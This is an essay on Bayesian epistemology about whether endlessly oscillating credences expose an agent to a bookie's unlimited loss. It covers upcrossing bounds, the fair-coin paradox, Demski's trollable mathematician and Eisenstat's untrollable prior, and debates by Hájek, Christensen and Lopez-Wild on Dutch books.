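The reinvesting bettor's strategy also gives a limit on how likely repeated swings are for an agent who satisfies condition M. She thinks all his bets are fair, and he never goes into debt, so she gives him at most a 1 in K chance of ever multiplying his money by K. If there are at least k upcrossings, he multiplies his money by at least (b/a)ᵏ, so she gives that many upcrossings a probability of at most (a/b)ᵏ. For the levels 0.40 and 0.60, this is (2/3)ᵏ. Lester Dubins published this inequality in 1962. Adding up 2/3, 4/9, 8/27 and so on gives an expected number of upcrossings of at most 2,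 the same bound as in Doob's proof.

### How many swings should a coherent agent expect?

A Dutch book shows directly why a single rise from 0.40 to 0.60 can't have a probability above 2/3. Suppose an agent's credence in φ is 0.40 today, and she is 90% confident that it will reach 0.60 within a hundred days. A bookie makes two purchases:

- He buys a share in φ from her for 40 cents.
- He pays her 6 cents for a ticket worth 60 cents if her credence does not reach 0.60 within the hundred days. Six cents is her price, because she gives this a 10% chance.

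If her credence reaches 0.60, he sells her the share for at least 60 cents. If it doesn't, the ticket pays him 60 cents and he keeps the share. He has spent 46 cents and gets back at least 60, so he makes at least 14 cents either way. His guaranteed profit disappears only if the ticket costs at least 20 cents, so she must give at least a 1/3 chance to her credence not reaching 0.60 in time.

This bookie also follows the classical rule, since he uses only her present credences and is certain to profit. If she were certain her credence would reach 0.60 by the deadline, she would give him the ticket for nothing, and he would make at least 20 cents. An agent who has planned when her credence will swing is therefore open to an ordinary Dutch book from the first day, and the classical rule protects only an agent who oscillates without having expected to.

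Falls are subject to the same limit as rises. When her credence in φ falls from 0.60 to 0.40, her credence in not-φ rises from 0.40 to 0.60, so the probability of a fall is also at most 2/3. To complete k upcrossings, starting from 0.40 or below, her credence has to rise k times and fall k − 1 times in between. Each of these moves has a probability of at most 2/3, given everything that happened before it, so the probability of k upcrossings is at most

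(2/3)²ᵏ⁻¹.

| Upcrossings from 0.40 to 0.60 | Dubins's limit, (2/3)ᵏ | Limit for credences, (2/3)²ᵏ⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 67% | 67% |
| at least 2 | 44% | 30% |
| at least 3 | 30% | 13% |
| at least 5 | 13% | 2.6% |
| at least 10 | 1.7% | 0.05% |

The expected number is the sum of the limits for 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is

2/3 + (2/3)³ + (2/3)⁵ + … = 1.2.

Dubins's limit is looser because it covers any martingale that can't go below 0, including those with no upper bound. Leike and Hutter explain that a martingale with no upper bound can be almost certain to come back down after a rise, because a tiny chance of rising enormously balances the likely fall. A credence can't rise above 1, so after a rise there must be a real chance that it never comes back down.

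For any two levels a < b, the probability that a credence rises from a to b is at most a/b, and the probability that it falls from b to a is at most (1 − b)/(1 − a). A swing of a given size is easiest to repeat near the middle of the scale. The probability of falling from 0.60 to 0.40 and then returning to 0.60 can be as high as 44%, but for a fall from 0.90 to 0.70 and a return to 0.90 it is at most 26%, because someone at 0.90 has at most a 1 in 3 chance of falling to 0.70.

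A coherent agent can reach these limits exactly. Suppose that whenever her credence is 0.40, it moves next to 0.60 with probability 2/3 or to 0 with probability 1/3, and whenever it is 0.60, it moves to 0.40 with probability 2/3 or to 1 with probability 1/3. It stays at 0 or 1 once it gets there. In both cases her expected next credence equals her current one, since 2/3 × 0.60 = 0.40 and 2/3 × 0.40 + 1/3 = 0.60. If she starts at 0.40, her expected number of upcrossings is exactly 1.2, and the probability of at least three is about 13%. So three upcrossings are no evidence of irrationality by this standard. Ten or more would surprise her a great deal, since their probability is about 1 in 2,200.

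### Bounds on changing one's mind

Upcrossings count swings between two fixed levels, so they can miss many changes of mind. Suppose a credence goes from 0.2 to 0.5, back to 0.3, up to 0.7, back to 0.5 and up to 0.9. It changes direction four times, and every move is at least 0.2, but it makes only one upcrossing from 0.40 to 0.60.

Ernest Davis studied such changes of mind in *Bounding changes in probability over time* (2013). He counted how often a credence alternately falls and rises by at least some amount α, measuring each change from where the credence stood when it completed the last one. According to Leike and Hutter, he proved that the probability of at least 2k such changes is no more than

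((1 − α)/(1 + α))²ᵏ,

and that no smaller limit holds in general. With α = 0.2, the fraction in brackets is 2/3. An agent should therefore give at most a 20% chance to four or more changes of at least 0.2, and at most 1.7% to ten or more. With α = 0.5 the fraction is 1/3, and the chance of six or more changes is at most 1 in 729.

The fraction in brackets is the upper limit on the probability of a rise from (1 − α)/2 to (1 + α)/2. These two levels are equally far from 1/2, and are 0.40 and 0.60 when α is 0.2. So letting the levels drift doesn't make a long series of changes more likely than the most favorable fixed pair would.

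Leike and Hutter (2014) give a simpler proof using Dubins's inequality. Their limit is weaker, with k in place of 2k in the exponent, because the inequality doesn't use the fact that credences can't exceed 1. They then show that the expected number of changes of at least α is at most 1/α. An agent should therefore expect no more than 5 changes of at least 0.2, and no more than 100 of at least 0.01. Using Davis's sharper limit in their calculation lowers the 5 to 2.6.

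These numbers don't depend on how much evidence the agent will see or how long she will live. Whether a detective expects to interview twenty witnesses or a thousand, the same limit applies to how many changes of at least 0.2 she can expect in her credence that the butler did it. If she expects more than that, she violates condition M somewhere.

The limits do allow infinitely many small changes. Leike and Hutter's main result is a martingale that, with probability as close to 1 as you like, swings back and forth across the value 1 forever, while its swings shrink towards zero. The swings must shrink quickly enough that their sizes have a finite sum. If the sizes are a constant multiple of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum is infinite, and Leike and Hutter prove that no martingale can keep up such swings forever with positive probability.

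The same is true of credences. A rise from 1/2 − d to 1/2 + d has probability at most (1 − 2d)/(1 + 2d), which is less than 1 − 2d, so it fails with probability greater than 2d. If d shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the failure probabilities have an infinite sum, and the probability of completing every rise is 0. An agent who satisfies condition M therefore assigns probability 1 to avoiding the unlimited loss that a credence completing every rise can cause, even though it converges.

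A credence can converge while the answer to a question that depends on it keeps changing. Leike and Hutter apply their martingale to the minimum description length principle, which selects the hypothesis that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. If two hypotheses P and Q are equally simple, it selects the one that gave the data the higher probability. They show that for many kinds of P there is a rival Q such that, if P is true, the choice is 90% likely to alternate between them forever. Choosing a different Q can bring this figure as close to 100% as they like. In that case, someone who began with credence 1/2 in each hypothesis would see her credences approach 1/2 while the more probable hypothesis kept changing. If the hypotheses were two diagnoses and she always treated the more probable one, she would switch treatments forever.

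## Why can a Bayesian oscillate forever, and is that a fault?

An agent who satisfies condition M is certain that her credence will settle, but she can be wrong. Demski's *Radical Probabilism* gives the example of a Bayesian, someone who starts with a set of credences called her prior and changes them only by conditionalization. She watches someone flip a fair coin, but the only hypotheses she considers are that it lands heads with probability 2/3 on every flip and that it does so with probability 1/3. She starts with credence 1/2 in each.

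Let φ be the hypothesis that the probability of heads is 2/3. Heads is twice as likely under φ as under the other hypothesis, so each head doubles her odds on φ and each tail halves them. If d is the number of heads so far minus the number of tails, her odds are 2ᵈ to 1, and her credence in φ is 2ᵈ/(2ᵈ + 1).

| Heads minus tails | −10 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
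| Credence in φ | 0.001 | 0.2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.8 | 0.999 |

Since the coin is fair, d is a random walk, equally likely to rise or fall by 1 on each flip. Such a walk returns to 0 infinitely often with probability 1. To see why, suppose its chance r of ever returning were less than 1. Each return starts the walk afresh, so the expected number of returns would be r + r² + r³ + …, which is finite. But the expected number of returns is also the sum, over all m ≥ 1, of the chance that d is 0 after 2m flips. That chance is about 1/√(πm), so the sum is infinite and r must be 1.

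Each time d returns to 0, her credence is back at 1/2, and the next flip moves it to 1/3 or 2/3. Her credence therefore changes by 1/6 infinitely often and has no limit. Even after a million flips, if there have been equal numbers of heads and tails, one more head moves her credence as much as the first one did.

Her credence is usually much further from 1/2. The walk reaches every whole number infinitely often, so her credence keeps coming as close as you like to both 0 and 1. After 10,000 flips there is a 94% chance that she is more than 99% sure of one of her two false hypotheses. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018), which studies how biologists choose between evolutionary trees, calls a version of this case with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 the "fair-coin paradox".

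### What the bookie earns

The bookie buys a share in φ from the Bayesian when her credence is 1/3 and sells it back to her when her credence is 2/3, so he makes 33 cents per cycle. All his profit comes from resale, because no number of flips proves or refutes φ.

In n flips of a fair coin, d returns to 0 about √(2n/π) times on average, or about 80 times in 10,000 flips. The walk crosses to the other side on half of these returns, and half of those crossings are upward, so he completes about 20 cycles.

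| Flips | Average number of cycles | Average profit from them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 | $0.58 |
| 10,000 | 19.7 | $6.57 |
| 1,000,000 | 199 | $66 |

His profit grows without bound, but only with the square root of the number of flips. It is also very uneven, and about 15% of the time he gets fewer than five cycles in 10,000 flips.

The agent herself would expect half a cycle on average, however long the flipping went on. She thinks her credence has a 3/4 chance of ever falling from 1/2 to 1/3, and then a 1/2 chance of completing each further rise or fall between 1/3 and 2/3. She therefore thinks the probability that it ever completes 20 cycles is about 1 in 730 billion.

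### How she can be certain and wrong

This doesn't contradict the theorem that a martingale between 0 and 1 converges with probability 1, because that probability is the agent's own. If the chance of heads is 2/3, the proportion of heads approaches 2/3 with probability 1, and likewise for 1/3. Both hypotheses therefore give probability 0 to the sequences in which the proportion approaches 1/2, and so does the agent, but a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability 1.

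She never learns from a flip that she has made a mistake. Leike and Hutter use the same two hypotheses to make this point about probability in general. Each hypothesis gives every finite record of n flips a probability of at least 1 in 3ⁿ, yet some sets of infinite sequences have probability 1 on one hypothesis and 0 on the other. So she can give positive credence to everything she will ever observe and still rule out the whole infinite sequence.

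The bet works only because φ is a single fixed claim. Her forecast of heads on the next flip also keeps changing, from 4/9 when her credence in φ is 1/3 to 5/9 when it is 2/3. But each forecast, like each of the weather forecaster's, is about a different proposition. A bookie can't buy at one forecast and sell at the next, because by then the coin has landed and his share is worth a dollar or nothing.

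Her forecasts are still poor, and Demski counts this against her too. Suppose we penalize a forecaster one bit when she gave probability 1/2 to what happened, two bits when she gave 1/4, and so on. Someone who always forecasts 1/2 gets a total penalty of 10,000 bits over 10,000 flips. If half of those flips are heads, this agent's total is about 10,850. She would do better if she kept her credence in φ near 1/2, which would keep her forecast near 1/2. Demski thinks a rational agent would notice that her credence always drops sharply after rising, and would stop raising it.

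### Adding the missing hypothesis

Demski presents the dispute as a dialogue between a Bayesian and a fictional Richard Jeffrey. The Bayesian's prior gives probability 0 to a fair coin, so she sees no reason to worry about how she would behave if she met one. She thinks anyone who believes the coin might be fair should have a prior that allows for it.

Even a small credence in a fair coin is enough to stop the oscillation. Suppose she gives credence 0.01 to a fair coin and 0.495 to each of the other two hypotheses. A head and a tail in a given order have probability 1/4 if the coin is fair and 2/9 under either of the other hypotheses, so each such pair of flips multiplies her odds on a fair coin by 9/8. If heads and tails stay level, her credence that the coin is fair passes 1/2 after about 80 flips and 99% after about 160. Her credences in the other two hypotheses both go to 0, so the bookie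 eventually has no more cycles to exploit.

This works for any hypothesis with a positive prior. If she gives credence 0.01 to the hypothesis that the coin is fair, her probability for any event is at least a hundredth of the event's probability under that hypothesis. So any event she gives probability 0 also has probability 0 if the coin is fair. If she is certain that her credence will converge, and the coin is fair, then it will converge with probability 1. Philosophers and computer scientists call the assumption that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses "realizability" or a "grain of truth".

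Even without that assumption, endless oscillation takes a coincidence, because her two hypotheses have to be exactly equally wrong. If the coin landed heads 51% of the time, d would drift upward. The bookie would complete an average of 12.5 cycles in total, and she would settle on φ, which is false but closer to the truth than its rival. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) explains that, in general, a Bayesian whose hypotheses are all false tends to concentrate her credence on those that best approximate the data, but that if several are equally good, her credence can alternate between them forever, as Berk proved in 1966.

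*Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009) describes an observer who believes that a coin's probability of heads is either 1/2 or 3/4. She may see overwhelming evidence against the first hypothesis, then overwhelming evidence against the second, and so on. The paper places the fault in her choice of hypotheses, since she remains stuck in this pattern only if she insists on keeping these two and no others after such an anomalous record. Most statisticians would drop them. But she can't adopt a new hypothesis by conditionalization, which can't raise a credence from 0. If she adds one halfway through, she changes her mind in a way that her rule doesn't allow.

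### Can the real world be among the hypotheses?

The fictional Jeffrey replies that the real world is too big for anyone to include among their hypotheses. When the Bayesian points to the progress of physics, Jeffrey answers that nobody can use the laws of physics directly to predict their experiences, because the calculations are too long.

He adds that even an ideal reasoner can't include among her hypotheses a world that contains someone who predicts her. Suppose an opponent can run the program that computes her credences. Whenever she thinks heads at least as likely as tails, he puts the coin down tails up, and otherwise he puts it down heads up. She never gives more than 1/2 to what happens, so she gives at most 1/2ⁿ to the first n outcomes together. If she had given a prior of 1/1,000 to a hypothesis that predicts all these outcomes, she would have to give at least 1/1,000 to any number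 of them together. But she gives at most 1/1,024 to the first ten, so she can't have given the hypothesis that prior. The same argument rules out any other positive prior.

The Bayesian answers that if one of her hypotheses is best, she will converge to it, even if it doesn't predict every outcome. Against the opponent who predicts her, that hypothesis may be "the coin is fair."

An agent's credence need not concentrate on the best available hypothesis, even when that hypothesis has a substantial prior. Grünwald and Langford construct a case where it doesn't in *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) explains that there are so many bad hypotheses that one of them is always ahead by luck, although which one keeps changing. This need not be oscillation in the sense that matters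 to the bookie, because if each bad hypothesis took the lead once and then faded for good, the agent's credence in every one of them would converge.

### Runs of 5, 25 and 125

There may also be no best hypothesis. Suppose the Bayesian now allows for every possible bias, with a prior spread evenly from 0 to 1. After h heads in n flips, her forecast for heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is called Laplace's rule of succession. This rule works well for any coin with a fixed bias, so the fictional Jeffrey proposes a coin that lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, with each run five times as long as the last.

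| Latest run | Flips so far | Forecast for heads | Credence that the bias is above 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 heads | 5 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 25 tails | 30 | 0.19 | 0.0001 |
| 125 heads | 155 | 0.83 | above 0.9999 |
| 625 tails | 780 | 0.17 | below 0.0001 |

The proportion of heads swings forever between about 1/6 and 5/6, so no single bias remains the best supported. The bookie can use only the last column, because its claim, "the bias is above 1/2", stays the same throughout. He can buy a share in that claim during each run of tails and sell it during the next run of heads. Each cycle takes about 25 times as long as the one before, and he completes four in the first 12 million flips.

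The Bayesian can repair her prior again. Suppose she assigns a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that the runs grow fivefold, and the rest to her old prior. The old prior gives the first 30 flips a probability of about 1 in 4.4 million, while the new hypothesis predicts them exactly. After those 30 flips she favors the new hypothesis by more than 4 to 1, and after five more heads she favors it by more than 6,000 to 1.

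Her critic can then invent another sequence, and she can add another hypothesis. Demski isn't sure who would win. But he has the Bayesian agree that a good prior should make credences converge, and that conditionalization doesn't always achieve this. Convergence therefore has to come from the choice of prior, and more data won't help if the prior leaves out every good hypothesis. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) similarly distinguishes a badly weighted prior, whose influence fades as data accumulate, from a wrong set of hypotheses, which is more troublesome.

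### Leading a mathematician back and forth

In mathematics, the problem is harder to dismiss by saying that the reasoner needs one more hypothesis. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski considers a reasoner who conditionalizes on theorems as she sees them proved. Her credences are computable, respect the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and are never 0 for a theorem. A "troll" who shows her only correct proofs, but chooses which ones and in what order, can raise or lower her credence in an undecidable sentence x as far as he likes, as many times as he likes.

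Demski credits the simplest version of the proof mainly to Scott Garrabrant. To lower her credence in x, the troll does the following:

1. He finds a theorem t to which she gives a credence of at most 1/2 on the supposition that x is true. There must be one. If she gave every theorem more than 1/2 on that supposition, she would give every refutable sentence less than 1/2, and her credences would provide a program for telling the two apart. Logicians have proved that no such program exists.
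2. He shows her a proof of "if x, then t". This is a theorem because t is.
3. She rules out the possibility that x is true and t is false. That removes at least half of her credence in x and none of her credence in not-x, so her odds on x fall by at least half.

To raise her credence, the troll does the same with not-x in place of x. If each proof changes the odds by a factor of 2, one proof takes her from 1/2 to 1/3, and two proofs of the opposite kind then take her to 2/3. Her credence moves as it did with the coin flips, except that the troll chooses the direction of each move.

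Mathematicians sometimes react similarly to real theorems. The axiom of choice implies that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Demski suggests that learning of this result, the Banach–Tarski paradox, may reasonably make someone doubt the axiom. The troll's theorems differ in that t is provable, and he gains by withholding the proof. If she regards x and t as independent, a proof of t would return her credence in x to its original value.

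Her trouble has the same source as the coin-watcher's. Her credence in x after n theorems is her original credence that x and all n theorems are true, divided by her original credence that all n theorems are true. Neither quantity can rise as n grows, so both have limits, and their ratio has a limit too unless the denominator goes to 0. The troll can therefore keep her oscillating only if her prior gave probability 0 to all those theorems being true together. In that case she has ruled out that arithmetic is as its axioms imply, which is not an exotic possibility.

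Demski worries less about actual trolls than about reasoners who mislead themselves by looking at proofs in an unlucky order. A bad order can affect decidable sentences too, making a reasoner very confident of something that she will later see refuted. Conditionalizing on "t is provable" instead of on t changes which sentences the troll can manipulate, but doesn't stop him. Someone at the research institute MIRI suggested to Demski that the reasoner should take account of who is choosing the proofs, just as you would draw different conclusions from a handful of red balls if you knew that someone had picked them out for you. In a follow-up, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, Demski sketches an argument that trolling is fairly easy, which he thinks rules out some of these solutions. By contrast, a logical inductor's prices converge whatever the order of the proofs.

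### A prior that no order of proofs can mislead

*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes Sam Eisenstat's Bayesian reasoner, whose credences no one can make oscillate forever. The construction starts with a probability distribution μ that gives every sentence a nonzero probability. The reasoner imagines that nature announces true sentences one at a time, drawing each from μ and rejecting any that contradicts the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Her credence in x is the probability that nature ever announces x. When someone proves t, she conditionalizes on t being the next sentence announced, not just on t being true.

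As long as x remains open, the next announcement is x with probability at least μ(x) and not-x with probability at least μ(not-x). So her credence in x stays between μ(x) and 1 − μ(not-x), whatever she has seen. If μ(x) and μ(not-x) are both 0.1, her credence stays between 0.1 and 0.9. By contrast, ten of the troll's proofs would take an ordinary conditionalizer's credence from 1/2 to less than 1/1,000.

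These bounds alone would let her swing between 0.1 and 0.9 forever, but she converges for a further reason. Some finite collection of sentences includes x and not-x and is so large that μ gives a total of only 0.001 to the sentences outside it. There are only finitely many ways to assign truth values to the sentences in the collection, so after some day the proofs rule out no more of them. From then on, a new theorem can affect her credence in x only through sentences outside the collection. But she puts the chance that nature announces one of those before it settles x at less than 1%, because μ gives x alone a hundred times their combined probability. Later theorems can therefore hardly move her credence, and a larger collection makes the possible movement as small as you like. The limit depends on which theorems she eventually sees, not on their order.

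Eisenstat's prior shows that a reasoner can conditionalize and still converge in every case, even when her picture of the world is wrong. She treats theorems as draws from μ, which they aren't really, and certainly not when a troll chooses them. In the discussion of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, one commenter calls this way of escaping the troll "a bit cheaty". However long the troll has been selecting proofs against x, she expects the next announcement to come from the same distribution as before, so she never learns that he is selecting them.

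Another commenter objects that the bounds protect very few sentences. The probabilities in μ add up to 1, so at most 1,000 sentences can have a probability of 0.001 or more. For every other sentence, a troll may still be able to push her credence below 0.001 or above 0.999 before it settles.

After Eisenstat's result, Demski wrote in *Radical Probabilism* that he suspected every prior with guaranteed convergence would "either be really dumb, or uncomputable". Eisenstat's prior is computable to any accuracy, so its weakness must be how little it learns. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* looks for a better version based on programs that print lists of sentences, which would let the reasoner give positive probability to some infinite patterns in what she is shown.

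## Does being open to endless loss make an agent irrational?

The coin-watcher who considers only two biases loses money forever if the coin is fair, even though she follows Bayes' rule at every flip. Anyone who calls her irrational for this is inferring a fault in her beliefs from her losses. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) compares such inferences to recognizing false prophets by their behavior.

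The betting argument works only if the agent's losses to the bookie are evidence of a mistake in the agent's thinking. Harm that follows from a belief isn't always such evidence. The philosopher David Christensen, in an example that Hájek repeats, imagines a Bayesian Thought Police who torture everyone who breaks the laws of probability. Breaking those laws would then be very unwise, but the torture would not be evidence of a mistake in anyone's thinking.

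### Two people who disagree

Suppose Jack has credence 0.3 that it will rain tomorrow and Jill has credence 0.4. A bookie buys a share from Jack for 30 cents and sells one to Jill for 40, so he makes 10 cents whatever the weather. Hájek, citing Hacking, traces the idea of profiting from two people with different odds to the Indian mathematician Mahaviracarya, around the end of the ninth century.

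Nobody would conclude that Jack or Jill is irrational. Christensen made this point in 1991 about a husband and wife, and used it against Dutch book arguments in which the bets are made at different times. If a couple can disagree, why can't a person disagree with her earlier self? Each of the bookie's cycles is a trade of this kind, with the agent's Monday credence of 0.38 in place of Jack's and her Tuesday credence of 0.62 in place of Jill's. Demski accepts the point for a single change of mind, since *Radical Probabilism* allows a rational agent to move from almost any credence to almost any other.

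Suppose nobody ever proves or refutes φ, and Jack and Jill keep credences of 0.3 and 0.4 in it forever. The bookie can repeat the trade every day, buying a bet on φ from Jack and selling it to Jill, and their joint losses will grow without limit. Yet both credences have settled, so an unlimited joint loss doesn't show that either person is at fault.

One difference is that the bookie needs both Jack and Jill to make a profit, since with Jack alone he would buy and sell at the same price, 30 cents. The oscillating agent loses money by herself. But this may only mean that her Monday self and her Tuesday self share their money, just as a couple with a joint bank account do.

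A better way to distinguish the cases is by the evidence available in each. Jill may not know what Jack knows, and she has no duty to think as he does. But on Tuesday the agent usually remembers what she thought on Monday and why. If she has learned something since, that may explain a move from 0.38 to 0.62. It is much harder to explain why new evidence should keep overturning the opinion she formed on earlier evidence, by the same amount each time, forever.

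Even between two people, endless disagreement sometimes means that at least one is at fault. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) describes two forecasters and a bettor called Sceptic who tests them. Sceptic has a strategy that discredits at least one forecaster if their opinions don't converge, and a version of it works in Jeffrey's setting, where no evidence is certain. The strategy need not discredit both, so one of them may have been right. Jack and Jill are safer from being discredited than these forecasters because nothing ever tests their opinions about φ.

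The appeal to evidence assumes that the agent keeps the evidence she has. In William Talbott's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, a woman ate spaghetti last night and is 99% sure of it. She expects that in a year she will have forgotten the dinner and have credence 0.1 that it was spaghetti, because she has spaghetti about once every ten days. Now suppose that she keeps a diary, rereads the entry every few years, and forgets it again each time. Her credence would swing between 0.1 and 0.99 for the rest of her life. A bookie would make 89 cents on every rise because of her poor memory, without any fault in her reasoning.

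Christopher Hitchcock responds to Talbott's original case by arguing that the bookie exploits information the woman has lost, including her memory of the earlier bets. That answer is less convincing for the diary reader. The bookie who buys low and sells high needs to know only her price today and whether he has a share, and she could know both by keeping a ledger. It is simpler to restrict the requirement to agents who don't lose evidence.

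Christensen's comparison therefore shows that we can't infer irrationality from a single cycle, or from the number of cycles alone. It doesn't show that an agent who remembers all her past swings in credence is rational.

### What would the inconsistency be?

On the reading of Dutch books that goes back to Ramsey, the lost money only illustrates the flaw of valuing the same thing in two ways. Brad Armendt, whom Hájek quotes, describes this flaw as giving "at the same time, two different choice-guiding evaluations to the same thing". The oscillating agent gives a share two values at different times, so any inconsistency would have to be among its valuations on a single day.

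We can find a fault in the agent if she expects her credence to swing. If she is sure on Monday that it will soon pass 0.60, but sells a share for 38 cents, she violates condition M, and a classical bookie can profit from her Monday prices alone. Philosophers disagree about how serious this fault is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats planning to depart from one's own conditional credences as worse than having different credences at different times. But it treats breaking the laws of probability as closer to believing a contradiction than such a plan is. Rachael Briggs, whom the entry cites, describes violations of condition M as self-doubt rather than incoherence.

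An agent who doesn't expect the swings has no such double valuation. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* describes the classical bookie as someone who looks at the agent's "credence spreadsheet", a list of claims with her credence in each. He knows nothing else about the world, because whether she is incoherent depends only on her credences. Suppose he sees the coin-watcher's spreadsheet before the first flip. She will lose forever if the coin is fair, but if it lands heads two times in three, her credence will settle and her losses will stop. He therefore can't find a guaranteed loss in the spreadsheet.

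Her endless loss must therefore point to something other than inconsistency. Logical induction suggests that her fault is failing to learn from her own record. A short, fixed program can find a profitable pattern in her prices, yet she never corrects it, although she can see the same prices and may have far more time to think.

Hájek draws a similar distinction when he asks what is wrong with someone who values two logically equivalent bets differently. She may have contradicted herself, which he calls a sin of commission, or she may only have failed to notice that the bets are equivalent, a sin of omission. He adds that the difference may not matter if ideal rationality forbids both. For people who aren't ideal it matters a lot, since we forgive many omissions. On the dramatizing reading, then, an agent who expects to oscillate is irrational. Anyone who wants to say the same of agents who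 oscillate without expecting to has to count learning from one's own past credences as part of rationality.

### A partner who always loses

Over the five days of the ledger, the agent lost 55 cents to the bookie. A partner who made the opposite trades would sell her a share at 38 cents, buy it back at 62, sell her another at 35 and buy that one back at 66. She would gain 55 cents, and if her credence swung forever, her gains from such trades would grow without limit.

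Hájek has raised this problem for ordinary Dutch books. If a set of bets guarantees the agent a loss, the reverse bets guarantee her a gain. A mirror-image argument would conclude that we ought to break the laws of probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hájek calls this the "Czech Book Argument". His solution is to note that an agent should accept favorable bets as well as exactly fair ones.

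This removes the symmetry, because coherent agents can then have guaranteed gains too. Someone whose credence in φ is always 0.5 would also buy from the partner at 38 and 35 cents and sell to him at 62 and 66, making the same 55 cents. But the bookie can't exploit her as he does the oscillating agent, because she never sells a share for less than 50 cents or pays more than 50 for one. A steady agent can therefore gain everything the oscillating agent gains from the partner's generosity, while avoiding losses to which the oscillating agent is open.

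Whether this gives her a practical reason to settle depends on whom she will meet. As Hájek points out, anyone who goes to Venice might die painfully there, but this is hardly a reason to stay away. An agent who expects to meet many people who offer her generous bets, and no bookies, has little reason to worry that her credences oscillate.

She can also refuse to bet. But if she refuses to sell at 38 cents because she has noticed that her price always recovers, she now thinks the share is worth more than 38 cents. Her credence is therefore above 0.38, and she considers her old credence too low.

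The generous partner is a problem only for people who think the fault lies in the loss itself. His steady losses are as good evidence of a pattern in her prices as the bookie's steady gains. Each man follows a fixed rule and gets the same result on every cycle because she keeps returning to credences she has abandoned.

### Losses without a date

No finite record violates the requirement to converge, so no one could ever show that an agent has broken it, and a mortal agent can't break it at all.

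A finite record can still give an agent reason to worry. If she satisfies condition M, she starts out almost certain that her credence won't complete ten upcrossings from 0.40 to 0.60. If it does, she should suspect that she has left out a hypothesis, though the upcrossings don't prove that she made a mistake. Her suspicion rests on how unlikely she thought the upcrossings were, not on the bookie's unlimited profit.

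Some philosophers also distrust any argument that needs infinitely many bets. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may eat as many as she likes, but if she eats infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. Each piece is worth eating whatever she does about the others, yet eating all of them is a disaster. According to Hájek, they conclude that a perfectly rational person can be vulnerable to an infinite Dutch book.

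Vann McGee constructed such a book from the flips of a fair coin. Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, sets out the bets, each of which is off if neither condition holds:

| Bet | The agent loses | The agent wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 if toss 1 is heads | £3 if toss 1 is tails |
| 2 | £4 if the first tail is on toss 1 | £12 if it is on toss 2 |
| 3 | £12 if the first tail is on toss 2 | £32 if it is on toss 3 |
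| 4 | £32 if the first tail is on toss 3 | £80 if it is on toss 4 |

Each bet is worth £1 to her on average. Bet 2, for example, is worth a quarter of £12 minus half of £4. But no matter when the first tail comes, she loses her winnings on the next bet and ends up £1 down. If no tail ever comes, she loses £1 on the first bet and the rest are off. An agent with impeccable credences about a fair coin is therefore certain to lose if she takes all the bets. Richard Pettigrew concluded from this that being open to an infinite Dutch book is no sign of irrationality.

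Lopez-Wild thinks Pettigrew went too far. He argues that the problem with McGee's bets is that the sums have no upper limit. After ten bets the agent has probably lost £1, but she has 1 chance in 1,024 of being £11,263 ahead, so on average she is £10 ahead. After n bets she is £n ahead on average, yet the complete series is worth −£1, so its value is not the limit of the values of its finite parts.

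Lopez-Wild therefore allows an infinite book only if its expected payoff is that limit. This condition always holds if the running totals stay within a fixed bound, as they do in any real casino. He shows that under this restriction, no book guarantees a loss for an agent whose credences are countably additive, but some book does for any agent whose credences are only finitely additive. He holds that a sure loss is a sign of irrationality only if the agent could have avoided it.

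Lopez-Wild's rule excludes the oscillating agent's endless loss. If the bookie trades with her forever, her running total has no lower bound, so the complete series has no finite payoff. But the bookie can profit without completing the series. Suppose he buys at 40 cents, sells at 60, and stops as soon as he is a dollar ahead, which takes five cycles, or ten trades. Along the way, she can never be more than 40 cents up or more than $1.40 down. If her credence keeps crossing the two levels, she is certain to lose the dollar. He could take $100 from her in the same way with a thousand trades.

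The comparison with Eve and with McGee's bettor therefore fails. Eve is better off with any finite number of pieces than with none, and McGee's bettor has made a favorable gamble if she stops after any finite number of bets. Both suffer a guaranteed loss only if they complete an infinite series. The oscillating agent loses another 20 cents by the end of each cycle.

Her loss is also avoidable in Lopez-Wild's sense, at least against efficient traders, because a logical inductor avoids it. But a logical inductor has to compute for far longer than the traders, so its success is a poor reason to blame an agent who has no more time to think than the traders do.

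Limiting the bookie to a dollar doesn't turn his strategy into a Dutch book, because he is still certain of his profit only if the swings continue. Doubts about infinite bets thus weaken the argument only slightly. A more serious problem is that the requirement sets no date by which credences must settle, so nobody can ever apply it to an actual record.

### Fees, price ranges and interest

Suppose the bookie pays a fee of c dollars for each share he buys or sells. If he buys at p − ε and sells at p + ε, he makes

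2ε − 2c = 2(ε − c)

on each cycle, so he earns nothing when ε is c or less. With a fee of 1 cent, he can't profit by trading between 0.50 and 0.52, however often the credence passes from one to the other. The argument then shows only that the gap between the upper and lower limits of her credence is at most 2c. With a 1-cent fee, her credence must eventually stay within a band about 2 cents wide, but may wander inside it forever.

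A fixed fee per trade gives her much less protection. If the fee is $1 and her credence swings between 0.50 and 0.51, the bookie can trade 300 shares at a time. He makes $3 on each rise, pays $2 in fees and keeps $1. His risk grows from 50 cents to about $151, but it is still limited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes Ramsey's observation that people may be reluctant "to bother with trifles". Larger stakes overcome that reluctance too, but they cause a different problem if the agent doesn't value her 300th dollar as much as her first.

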